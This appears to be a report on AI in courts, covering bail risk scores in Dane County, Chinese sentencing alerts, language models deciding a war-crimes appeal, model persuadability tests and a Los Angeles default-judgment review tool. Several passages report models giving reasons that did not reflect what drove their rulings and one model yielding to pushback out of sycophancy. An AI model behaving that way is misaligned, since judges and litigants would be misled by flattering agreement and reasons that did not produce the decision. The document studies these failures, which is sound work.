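Evidence from Dane County, Wisconsin, is stronger because chance determined which cases came with a score. After an arrest, a court official called a commissioner chooses between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail, which the arrested person must deposit to go free. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age, current charge and criminal record to rate, from one to six, the risk that they will miss court and the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation about bail.

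PBS Wisconsin described a hearing for a man who had three pending cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail. The official called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, in line with the assessment.

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides saw the assessment in a randomly chosen half of the hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), the latest published analysis of the trial, uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

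| | Assessment not shown (943 cases) | Assessment shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the recommendation was cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the recommendation was a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The recommendations changed only a few decisions. Commissioners matched them about 70% of the time without seeing them, so agreement alone is a poor measure of reliance. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. It also slightly changed who had to pay bail, but the overall share of defendants who had to pay stayed almost the same.

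*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results of the trial. The effect was larger for some groups. Among people who scored five out of six for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond with the assessment and 58% without it. Yet across the whole trial, new criminal activity before the original case ended occurred in 28% of cases with the assessment and 27% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

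### Did the advice improve decisions?

A commissioner can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Researchers can count only the first kind of mistake, because they never see what a person who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

Random assignment still makes it possible to compare the two groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 800 would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If commissioners give signature bonds to 600 of those 800 without the assessment and 610 with it, unnecessary cash bail falls from 200 cases to 190. The researchers don't need to know the figure of 800. As long as it is about the same in both groups, any rise in successful signature bonds equals the fall in unnecessary cash bail.

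Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) had earlier suggested that the assessment might make commissioners more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men. The later paper found no significant effect on the accuracy of decisions about either sex.

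Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the commissioner, mainly because it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. The commissioner's decisions were clearly better if an unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in a new crime. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the commissioner when given the same inputs as the assessment. That result is weak evidence about current models or models with access to the full case file.

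Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the lack of benefit. The assessment distinguished poorly between high-risk and low-risk people in Dane County, and bail seemed to affect few people's behaviour, which would limit the use of even an excellent forecast. They estimated that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not under cash bail.

A better forecast might still help elsewhere. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a machine-learning model's bail decisions cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. But that result depends on courts following the model, and the judges in these field studies often did not. Dane County announced, before the final results were available, that it would provide the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt,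 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have had modest effects at most and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. This is more reassuring when judges are free to ignore the advice than when they must respond to it.

### Alerts on draft sentences in China

China's alerts grew out of concerns about inconsistent sentences and control of judges. Court leaders used to review judgments before judges issued them. According to China Justice Observer, reforms that began in 2014 limited this power, but officials then worried about leaving judges unrestrained. The Supreme People's Court responded with a policy of similar judgments for similar cases. Sixth Tone reported in *Ordering the Courts* that in 2020 the court issued an opinion that encourages, and sometimes requires, judges to search for similar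 cases before deciding.

Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, used fieldwork and documents to study the systems built on this policy. They work roughly as follows:

1. The judge searches for similar cases, which an algorithm selects, and drafts a judgment.
2. The software compares the draft with earlier rulings or internal court guidelines.
3. If the draft differs too much, the software issues a warning. Some platforms also propose a correction.
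4. To keep the draft as it is, the judge must justify the difference to the court's leaders before going ahead.

The Diplomat (2019) described a version that also alerts the judge's superiors automatically so that they can start a supervision procedure, and reported that courts used it mainly for criminal sentences. The Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* reports that each court in the city of Yibin can choose which kinds of case to flag. The platform sends a warning to a higher court, where a person considers the case and can guide the lower court. If the same court hears an appeal, the defendant may be appealing to judges who have already influenced the sentence.

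Not every court has the same system. In 2024, *从经验理性到数字理性* ("From Experiential to Digital Rationality"), by Xiao, Ji and Niu, who work at a Shanghai district court, still proposed adding deviation warnings to platforms that find similar cases. China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings, according to AI Justice Atlas' *China*.

The Dane County assessment and the Chinese alerts differ in almost everything except that a person makes the final decision:

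| | Dane County assessment | Chinese deviation alert |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | The defendant's behaviour | The usual decision in similar cases |
| When it appears | Before the decision | After the judge has drafted a decision |
| Who receives it | The commissioner and both sides' lawyers | The judge and, in some systems, superiors or a higher court |
| What a judge must do to depart from it | Nothing, since the advice is not binding | Justify the departure to court leaders, in the systems Luo describes |

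### Why an alert is not reasoning review

A deviation alert compares the judge's draft with an expected sentence, which is a prediction of the outcome. The anonymous checker that Chen and colleagues proposed does the same. The alert looks like review because it comes after the judge has written the draft.

The Chinese paper *人工智能辅助法官决策研究* ("Research on AI-Assisted Judicial Decision-Making") describes a neural network trained to predict sentences from 460,486 published judgments. A second measure flags cases in which the court's sentence deviates from the prediction. Legal experts examined two of the flagged cases, which illustrate the method but are too few to show how often its warnings are justified. Models that predict prison terms are often wrong by a wide margin, so some warnings will reflect the model's error rather than the judge's.

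Suppose a judge drafts a sentence of eight months for a theft, and the system predicts twelve. A reasoning review might flag that the draft gives credit for a voluntary confession although the police record shows the defendant confessed only after seeing the camera footage. The judge can check that objection and correct the draft. A deviation alert shows only that eight months is unusually low. The reason could be a mistake about the confession, or that the defendant stole medicine for a sick child, which the system may not have taken into account.

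The duty to justify a departure can be useful because it makes judges explain unusual sentences, but it does not apply to expected ones. If the forecast is twelve months and a judge imposes twelve for a bad reason, the system issues no alert, so it does not protect a defendant who deserved eight.

### Pressure towards the average

Some Chinese scholars treat the average sentence as the proper starting point. Bai (2010), in *裸刑均值的意义* ("The Significance of the Mean Sentence"), argued that courts should derive the baseline sentence for a crime from the mean of the sentences they impose. Wu (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The Limits of Sentencing Discretion"), proposed respecting the discretion of judges who stay close to "collective experience" and correcting those who depart significantly from it.

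A good argument for this approach is that an average cancels out some of the whims of individual judges. In the bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, even a model trained to imitate judges did better at reducing crime than the judges did. Defendants can also fairly complain if their sentence depends on which judge hears the case.

In Wu's data, this problem appears real but limited. In nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments on five types of crime, the identity of the judge explained 5% to 11% of the variation in sentences, and only a few judges departed significantly from the collective average. Most of the variation therefore had other causes, including differences between the cases, and a warning about one draft doesn't identify the cause. There is much better reason for concern when a judge is unusually harsh across hundreds of cases and several types of crime.

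Zhou (2020), in *刑事案件“同案同判”的理性审视* ("A Rational Look at 'Same Case, Same Judgment' in Criminal Law"), objects that no two cases are identical and that some differences between sentences make them fairer. If judges move towards the average to avoid alerts, these differences disappear along with the arbitrary ones.

The effect can also build on itself. Suppose five judges sentence similar defendants to 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 months. The system flags any sentence more than one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) from the average. The flagged judges change their sentences just enough to avoid the alert, and the new sentences become the data for the next round.

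| Round | Sentences in months | Average | Standard deviation | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 | 12 | 4.2 | 6 and 18 |
| 2 | 8, 9, 12, 15, 16 | 12 | 3.2 | 8 and 16 |
| 3 | 9, 9, 12, 15, 15 | 12 | 2.7 | All except 12 |

By the third round, the system flags judges for giving the same sentences it accepted at the start. The average stays at 12 months, even if 12 months is too harsh. A fixed threshold would stop the range from narrowing further, but it would not correct a bad average.

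Judges can depart from an alert if they explain why. Luo's fieldwork does not measure how many do, but it suggests why they might not. Luo argues that having to justify deviations creates a presumption against independent reasoning, and a provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Fan (2025), in *被敞视的法官* ("The Judge under Observation"), similarly argues that digital supervision makes judges constantly visible to their superiors and tends to produce formal uniformity.

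For this reason, the American finding that judges often override advice does not apply to China. The Dane County commissioners could ignore a recommendation without obvious consequences for themselves. A Chinese judge may think an alert is wrong and still change the sentence to avoid a dispute with a superior. The defendant would then get the same sentence as if the judge had trusted the alert, even though this would not be automation bias.

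Courts can make past sentences available without this pressure. Cai's *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案* ("Foreign Experience and a Chinese Plan for Sentencing Information Systems") describes systems in countries including Canada, Australia and Israel that let judges look up similar cases, the range of sentences and the factors behind them. A judge can use such a system to notice that a draft is unusual and reconsider it, without having to defend it to a superior.

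## Language models that decide appeals or draft judges' reasons

A large language model can write a whole ruling, including the reasons, whereas risk scores and sentencing alerts give a judge only a number or a warning. Researchers can therefore give a model the same case as human judges and compare the results. *Judge AI*, by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago, reports such a comparison, using an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given first to 31 US federal judges and then to 91 law students.

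### One appeal in four versions

The appeal closely follows the case of Momčilo Perišić, the highest-ranking officer in the Yugoslav army, who supported Serb forces in the Bosnian war. An international tribunal convicted him in 2011 of aiding and abetting their crimes against Muslim civilians. Its appeals chamber overturned the conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved that his help was "specifically directed" towards the crimes.

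The participants had to decide whether the crime requires specific direction, and so whether to uphold the conviction. They received the agreed facts, both sides' written arguments, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal ruling. Spamann and Klöhn varied two things:

- *The precedent.* Some participants received a 2014 ruling that specific direction is unnecessary, which supports the conviction. The others received a 2004 ruling that it is necessary, which supports reversal.
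- *The defendant.* He was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

The defendant's later conduct should not affect the answer, because the dispute is about what the crime requires. (A judge could arguably treat remorse as a clue to what he had intended at the time.)

Posner and Saran used the 13 May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models. It could process about 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, but the trial judgment ran to about 229,000, so the model worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. They ran each version of the case 25 times, with some randomness in the output, and got 100 rulings. Because these are repeated answers from one system, they provide less evidence of how rulings vary than 100 human opinions would.

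The table gives the share of rulings that upheld the conviction, worked out from the differences and regression results in the paper.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

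The judges were significantly more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no significant effect on them. The model and the students were significantly influenced by the precedent, but not by how sympathetic the defendant was. Only about eight judges decided each version, which may explain why they upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the precedent was in his favour.

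The model followed precedent more than the judges did, but not strictly. When the precedent supported reversal, it still upheld the conviction in 76% of its rulings. Posner and Saran suspect the model learned from its training text that appeal courts usually uphold decisions.

The model's rulings were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the experiment later with the same 100 random seeds, which are settings meant to make a model's output repeatable, 24 of the results changed. A defendant could fairly object to a ruling that depends on when someone runs the program.

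### Newer models

Posner and Saran repeated the test on GPT-4o with other randomness settings and on six newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro. In 12 of the 14 repeats, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

Gemini 3 Pro's rates were closer to the students' than to the judges', but they still differed from the students' by 33 percentage points on average, and from the judges' by about 60. A model that always followed the precedent would differ by roughly 35 and 58 points, so Gemini 3 Pro seems to have followed precedent almost without exception.

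GPT-4.1 behaved differently. The precedent shifted its rulings in the wrong direction at one randomness setting and in the right direction at another. A court therefore can't assume that a test of one model, or even of one setting, applies to another.

The defendant's character affected the result in four of the eight repeats in which a model could read the complete documents, and in one of those four the effect was the opposite of its effect on the judges. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the subtle signs of sympathy because it read summaries. This is doubtful, because those signs were in the agreed facts and the written arguments, which GPT-4o received in full.

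Language models have also decided a more ordinary dispute, about which state's law should determine the damages after a car accident. They mostly followed the law and ignored sympathy, whereas neither the law nor sympathy had influenced the 61 judges in the original experiment.

### Does following precedent make a better judge?

The case for the model is that people in the same legal position should get the same result, whether or not the judge likes them. Judges who put their own views first can also defeat the purpose of a law. In Posner and Saran's example, New York's bail law tells judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will flee, but many judges also consider public safety and the seriousness of the crime, which the law was meant to exclude.

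The argument against following precedent strictly is that no rule anticipates every dispute, and judges who can depart from a rule can avoid absurd results. If earlier rulings had rejected text messages as safety reports, a model that always followed precedent would reject Anna Reid's claim, while a human judge might notice that warehouse workers now report nearly everything by text. In the war crimes case, the precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so a judge who departed from it made no legal error.

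However, this defence does not fit the judges in the experiment well. A judge who departs from precedent for a good reason can state the reason, and others can challenge it. These judges were more lenient towards the more likeable defendant, and none of them mentioned likeability.

Posner and Saran nevertheless think the model was probably the worse judge, because it decided like the students and nobody would prefer students to experienced judges. This argument is weak because students could be better than judges at applying a precedent to a written file and still be worse at the rest of the job. The experiment cannot show whether the model judged worse, because there is no agreed right answer to compare the rulings with. The tribunal required specific direction in 2013 and rejected the requirement a year later.

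They suggest that AI might decide low-stakes disputes in which people broadly agree that the rules should apply mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results. That would exclude most appeals, which tend to reach a higher court because the rule is unclear.

### Reasons that match the ruling

Each participant also wrote a short paragraph of reasons. Three judges, about 10% of the group, gave reasons that contradicted their ruling. All three had reversed the conviction but seemed to have meant to uphold it. Posner and Saran found no such mismatch in the model's 100 rulings.

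This consistency is useful in a drafting tool. But the comparison is a little unfair to the judges, who had one hour for a case with a trial judgment of about 164,000 words. Three slips are also too few to give a reliable error rate.

The content of the reasons differed too:

| Share of rulings that mention | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | 99% | 61% | 63% |
| The statute | 76% | 34% | 46% |
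| Effects on future behaviour | 0% | 16% | 63% |

The reasons given for a ruling can be consistent with it without having led to it. The judges' paragraphs didn't mention sympathy, although it had influenced their decisions. Three further tests show that the model's paragraphs could mislead in the same way.

In one experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, as real judges often do. Sympathy still had no significant effect on the rulings, and the effect of precedent disappeared. Yet 89% of the paragraphs cited precedent, so a reader would have thought it was deciding these cases.

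In another, they asked the model to decide as a legal realist, who also considers social and practical consequences. They used the version with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for upholding, in which GPT-4o had always upheld the conviction. It again upheld the conviction every time, but now justified the result by the realities of modern warfare and the need to hold people accountable.

Finally, they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. The defendant's character then did affect the answers, and again none of the explanations mentioned it. (Many newer models also reason privately before they answer, so their stated reasons may differ from that hidden text as well.)

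### How easily advocacy sways a model

Courts hear both sides because good arguments should be able to change a judge's mind. But a judge who simply sided with the better advocate would favour whoever could afford one. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how strongly the quality of advocacy affects a model's decision.

The researchers chose 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in every case, so competent lawyers could disagree about the answer. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, half for each side. The researchers then gave the facts, the legal question and one argument from each side to 20 "judges", which were language models with various reasoning settings. The two arguments always came from different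 advocates.

Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen side. If the quality of the arguments made no difference, each would therefore win about half its contests. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from an even split as

p = |m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of contests between them. If one advocate wins 75 contests out of 100, p is (75 − 25) ÷ 200 = 0.25. The score is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one of them always wins.

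Every judge model was persuadable to some extent. On average, the stronger advocate won 58% to about 70% of the time, depending on the judge model. When the advocates were furthest apart in skill, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger one won 63% to just over 90% of the time. Among the large commercial judge models, that range was about 66% to 79%.

The order of the arguments also affected the outcome, although it has no legal significance. The researchers reran the contests between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the parties in the opposite order. The large commercial models then picked a different winner in 11% to 18% of contests, and GPT-5-nano, a small model, did so in 58% at its lowest reasoning setting. A court could run every case in both orders and refer those with conflicting results to a person, but this would miss cases where the model gives the same wrong answer both times.

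A low persuadability score is not always a good sign. GPT-5-nano at its lowest setting had the lowest average score, apparently because it could hardly tell a strong argument from a weak one. When the researchers gave it only an argument against its earlier answer, it changed sides about 80% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a different weakness. It abandoned its original answer in 11% to 18% of trials when given only the opposing argument, but in 55% to 66% when the conversation also included that original answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. A judge who pushes back on a chatbot's draft may therefore get agreement and mistake it for confirmation.

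The legal content of the arguments explained some of their persuasiveness. Advocates given a summary of the real lawyers' arguments did better, although the advantage was mostly small. The judge models also seemed to respond to things that lawyers do not value. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the better one in only 100. The judge models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither graduate ranked it last.

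Suttle and Lillis's results show that a model's ruling can depend on who wrote the arguments. They don't show that models are easier to sway than human judges, who were not tested and may also favour the better advocate. If the company in Reid's case pays for a strong model and she writes her own claim, a model acting as the tribunal could increase the company's advantage. The researchers also noticed that models occasionally named a winner that their own reasoning did not support, so GPT-4o's perfect record in the war crimes case may not hold elsewhere.

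### Two orders that judges withdrew

The rulings in these experiments had no legal effect, but in the summer of 2025 two US federal judges issued real orders containing errors after members of their staff had used AI.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion on 30 June 2025 in a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers pointed out mistakes in it. Grassley (2025), a letter to Neals from the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, lists them. The opinion attributed to the defendants two statements that did not appear in the cited sources. It also credited court decisions with quotations they did not contain, and reported that courts had refused to dismiss cases they had in fact dismissed.

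Neals withdrew the opinion the next day and issued a new one in August. In a reply sent through the courts' Administrative Office, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Someone then filed an early draft that had not gone through the usual checks. Neals had already banned generative AI for research and drafting, but had told staff only orally.

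On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that applies until the court can consider a case more fully. According to Grassley's letter to Wingate (2025), the order named people who were not parties to the case, misquoted the law and made factual statements that the record did not support. It also relied on declarations by four people who appeared nowhere in the case.

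Wingate (2025) answered that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to bring together public information from the case file. Again, the court had published an early draft that skipped the review process. The defendants asked for a correction, and Wingate replaced the order three days after issuing it.

Both judges removed the faulty documents from public view, saying that people might otherwise rely on them. Removing them also made the mistakes harder to study. Grassley complained that Neals's new opinion did not mention the old one, but Neals pointed to a footnote saying the court had issued a preliminary draft by accident.

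The two judges then changed their procedures. Neals put the ban in writing and strengthened the review of opinions. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to check every draft independently. His staff must also print all cited cases from a legal database and attach them to the final draft.

Wingate's printing rule would catch an invented case, but most of the errors Grassley listed in the Mississippi order concerned people and facts. Only a comparison with the case file would reveal that four witnesses were not part of the case, so the second clerk has to check the evidence as well as the law. Wingate said the mistakes did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result. That is hard to accept fully, because a judge normally grants an emergency order partly on the strength of the evidence.

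Both letters blame the missed review more than the software. That is reasonable for the errors on Grassley's lists, all of which a careful reader could have found. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that review works less well for omissions. A reader can check a false quotation in a draft, but nothing in the draft shows that an important precedent or fact is missing. To find the omission, the reader has to repeat the research that the tool was supposed to save.

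Williams, who works at a New York appeal court, also describes the state's rules for judges. Under the courts' AI policy, general-purpose AI tools are unsuitable for legal writing and research. An advisory committee says judges may delegate drafting to AI but must exercise their own judgment.

Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reported that other judges and law professors objected to Neals's response and saw more to gain from embracing the technology. Ho and Martin's *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026) proposes a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, where courts could test leading models. Courts could measure problems like the effect of argument order there before using a model in a real case.

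### What judges report, and what New York may punish

AI use among federal judges is common but mostly occasional. More than 60% of the 112 judges who answered the survey by Jaitley and colleagues had used an AI tool in their judicial work at least once, most often for legal research. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that only 22.4% used one weekly or daily and that a third allowed their staff to use them. Even if the respondents were typical of the 1,738 judges from whom the researchers drew their sample, the 60% figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

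Judges can also report only the AI use they know about. Before the defendants' letter arrived, Neals could have truthfully answered a survey by saying that nobody in chambers had permission to use AI for research, and the survey would have missed the intern's use of it.

The Post-Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) reported that New York State Senator Michelle Hinchey had introduced a bill to prohibit judges from using fabricated legal authority in their decisions. The bill aims to create disciplinary consequences for judges who use AI recklessly, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026).

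According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bill Targets Judges Who Use Fabricated Legal Sources* (2026), the New York bill applies to a judge who "knowingly or recklessly" relies on an invented source, or on a seriously false description of a real one, if the falsehood could affect the legal analysis, the outcome or a party's substantial rights. The bill does not ban AI, and a violation would not automatically overturn the ruling. In mid-November 2026, the bill was still before the Senate's Rules Committee.

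A New York law could not discipline federal judges in New Jersey or Mississippi, but their orders illustrate its limits. It clearly covers invented quotations from court decisions. It does not seem to cover invented statements by a company or witnesses who do not exist in the case, because these are false evidence rather than false legal authority. It is also unclear whether a judge would count as reckless if an intern secretly broke the rules.

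### A justification for either side

Even when everything in a draft is accurate, its reasons may not support the result, or may support the opposite result just as well. This is a harder problem than invented sources, which can be detected.

In the version of the war crimes experiment with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for reversal, GPT-4o received the same file 25 times. It upheld the conviction about 20 times and reversed it about five times, and its reasons matched its conclusion every time. A judge who saw only one of these rulings would have had no sign that the same program could argue the other way.

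Suppose the judge in Reid's case found the supervisor honest and is inclined to rule for the company. A model asked to draft that ruling might write that the tribunal accepts the supervisor's evidence, that the lateness records support it, and that the company had therefore decided to dismiss Reid before she sent her text. Asked for the opposite ruling, it might write that the company had tolerated her lateness for months and acted only after she complained. Both drafts would use real evidence and read like a judge's reasons.

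If the judge had to write the reasons, the first version might have been hard to write. The judge would have looked for a document confirming the date of the company's decision, found none and perhaps reconsidered. Prompting this kind of check is one purpose of requiring judges to give reasons. A model can fill the gap with a fluent sentence, which removes the difficulty that would have alerted the judge.

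The judge may then sign the draft because it reads well and reaches the expected result. Reid would receive reasons that nobody had used to decide her case. The usual safeguards would do little for her, because a citation check would find nothing wrong, the New York bill would not apply, and an appeal court would normally accept the tribunal's findings of fact.

The danger is smaller if the judge writes down the result, the main reasons and the supporting evidence before asking for a draft. The judge can then easily identify anything the model adds, and decide whether it is true and whether it played any part in the decision. The judge saves less time this way, but the model can still organise and polish the text.

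No one knows how often judges would adopt reasons they had not thought through. The bail decisions in Dane County are a poor guide, because an official can ignore a risk score without having to replace it, while a judge who rejects a finished draft has to write or commission another. Researchers could test this directly by giving judges the same case file with a draft ruling for a randomly chosen side, and counting how often the judges' decisions followed the draft.

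## Checking default judgments in Los Angeles against legal requirements

Researchers at Stanford University, working with judges and staff of the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, have designed a tool for reviewing requests for default judgment, a ruling against a defendant who never responded to the lawsuit. The tool answers set questions about a case file, such as whether the file proves the date of a debtor's last payment. This task is much narrower than drafting rulings, where a model can write convincing reasons for either side.

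In a debt case, the plaintiff must wait at least 30 days after delivering the lawsuit before asking for a default judgment, according to California Courts' *What to expect if you default in a debt case*. The judgment may allow the plaintiff to take the money from the defendant's pay or bank account.

Many plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that buy consumer debts the original lender has written off. Since 2014, California has required them to support a request for default judgment with the contract or a similar document, and with sworn business records that show who owns the debt and how much the defendant owed. If a debt buyer has not complied, the court "shall not enter a default judgment" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

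Debt Collection Lab's *More Paper in California*, a study of over 1.6 million cases filed between 2011 and 2020, found that these rules lowered the rate of default judgments for third-party creditors compared with original lenders. But someone has to check the documents. The Judicial Council of California's *Civil Practice and Procedure* (2017) reports that in 2016 the state's Attorney General worried that courts were granting many default judgments to debt buyers who had not complied with the rules. Debt buyers now have to use a request form that lists the requirements.

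### Four minutes for 55 pages

Normally the defendant would point out a missing document, but *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that defendants in Los Angeles respond in only 6% of debt cases. In more than 100,000 debt lawsuits filed in the county since July 2022, 97.6% of defendants had no lawyer, according to Debt Collection Lab's *Los Angeles County*.

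The court's staff are therefore often the only people who check the plaintiff's documents. They receive up to 30,000 debt requests a year and spend about four minutes on each. The files in the Stanford study averaged about 55 pages, which would leave a little over four seconds per page.

The researchers audited 188 debt-buyer cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted default judgment:

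- In 4%, the court should have refused. For example, the debt buyer had sued too late or had not proved that it owned the debt.
- In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, because the request did not match the original complaint.
- In 32%, the debt buyer should have corrected its complaint first.

Worledge and colleagues call the errors in the last group minor because the plaintiff could probably fix them, but these errors can still matter to a defendant. Schwartz (2026) points out in *Can AI reduce the work it creates?*, a column in a California legal newspaper, that a plaintiff who has to amend a complaint may need to deliver it again and start over, which would give the defendant another chance to respond.

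If the 4% rate held for all 30,000 requests, the court would wrongly grant about 1,200 a year. The estimate is rough because 4% of 188 is only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%. The audit also covered only debt buyers, who may make different mistakes from banks that sue over their own loans.

### Why past decisions were the wrong answer key

The audit included a random sample of 92 requests, chosen without regard to whether the court had granted them. The court had granted them all, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The table compares two imaginary systems on these cases. One always answers "granted", and the other refuses only the six defective requests.

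| System | Matches the court's decisions | Correct according to the audit | Barring defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "granted" | 92 of 92 (100%) | 86 of 92 (93%) | 0 of 6 |
| Refuses the six defective requests | 86 of 92 (93%) | 92 of 92 (100%) | 6 of 6 |

A test of outcome prediction would give the first system a perfect score and lower the second system's score for every defect it found. Macro-F1 would not fix this, because the court reached the same outcome in every case in this sample. A model trained on these decisions would learn to approve everything.

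The Stanford team had law students label the cases rather than treat the court's decisions as correct answers. The team argued that court staff had made those decisions under time pressure, and that copying them could repeat any past bias. A lawyer on the team trained the students to check each file against detailed guidelines, which took them about 14 minutes per case. Three students checked every case independently, and the majority answer became the label.

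The students did not always agree. On whether the file proved the balance of the debt, the first two answers matched in 92% of cases. Nearly all files meet this requirement, however, so they would have matched in about 84% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

which gives (0.92 − 0.84) ÷ (1 − 0.84) = 0.50, usually considered moderate. For the other requirements with any defects, kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.77. The third answer settled the disagreements, but some labels are probably still wrong.

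The labels also depend on the guidelines, which the researchers wrote with the court's judges and attorneys. The same legal requirements shaped the software, so a misreading of the law could affect both the labels and the software, and testing one against the other would not reveal it. Some Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter approach to hearsay, which would change the correct answers for some files.

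### From scanned pages to a cited recommendation

The tool, called the Default Assistant, works through a file in five steps:

1. Text-recognition software converts the scanned documents into text and preserves tables and headings.
2. The program splits the text into pages and stores each page with a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. For each question, it retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant.
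4. The language model GPT-4.1 picks out quotes and tables from those pages. The program searches for each one in the original file, discards any it cannot find and replaces the others with the exact original text.
5. GPT-4.1 uses the remaining passages to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and writes a short explanation with citations.

In one case, one question was whether the complaint gave the date of the last payment. The assistant recommended "satisfied" and quoted a sentence from page 2 that gave the date as 4 December 2022. A reviewer could open the page to check. Separate questions were whether sworn records supported the date and whether the debt buyer had sued within four years of it. If any part is "not satisfied", the whole requirement fails.

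The search in step 4 guards against invented quotations, one of the problems in the order that Judge Neals withdrew. It cannot guarantee that a real quotation supports the recommendation, or that the assistant has seen everything relevant. For example, if step 3 misses a bank statement on page 40 showing that the last payment was actually in 2018, the reviewer sees an accurate quotation of the wrong date. Worledge and colleagues report that retrieval failures were rare in the 20 cases they used to develop the tool.

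They also tested whether a defendant's name affected the recommendations by running each of 155 cases eight times, with names that people tend to associate with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white men or women. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between any two groups, which is good evidence that the name alone makes little difference. They did not vary addresses or spending patterns, which can also hint at someone's background, or examine how human reviewers respond to the names.

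### A trial with 66 law students

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review files with or without the assistant, to test whether it helps people. The students first had 80 minutes of training, designed with a court attorney who specialises in these reviews. Each then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The website counted any unanswered question as "satisfied".

With the assistant, the students' average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and they spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The table shows the results for 204 reviews in each group, with the numbers of defects found calculated from the published rates.

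| Requirement | Accuracy without → with assistant | Defects found without → with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date proved, and lawsuit filed within four years | 78% → 88% | 29 → 31 of 32 | 34% |
| Debtor's last known address proved | 85% → 92% | 13 → 12 of 19 | 31% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% → 91% | 11 → 17 of 18 | 24% |
| Balance proved | 86% → 95% | 11 → 12 of 14 | 30% |
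| Chain of ownership proved | 88% → 93% | 3 → 3 of 6 | 18% |
| Document shows the defendant agreed to the debt | 95% → 98% | No defects | 7% |
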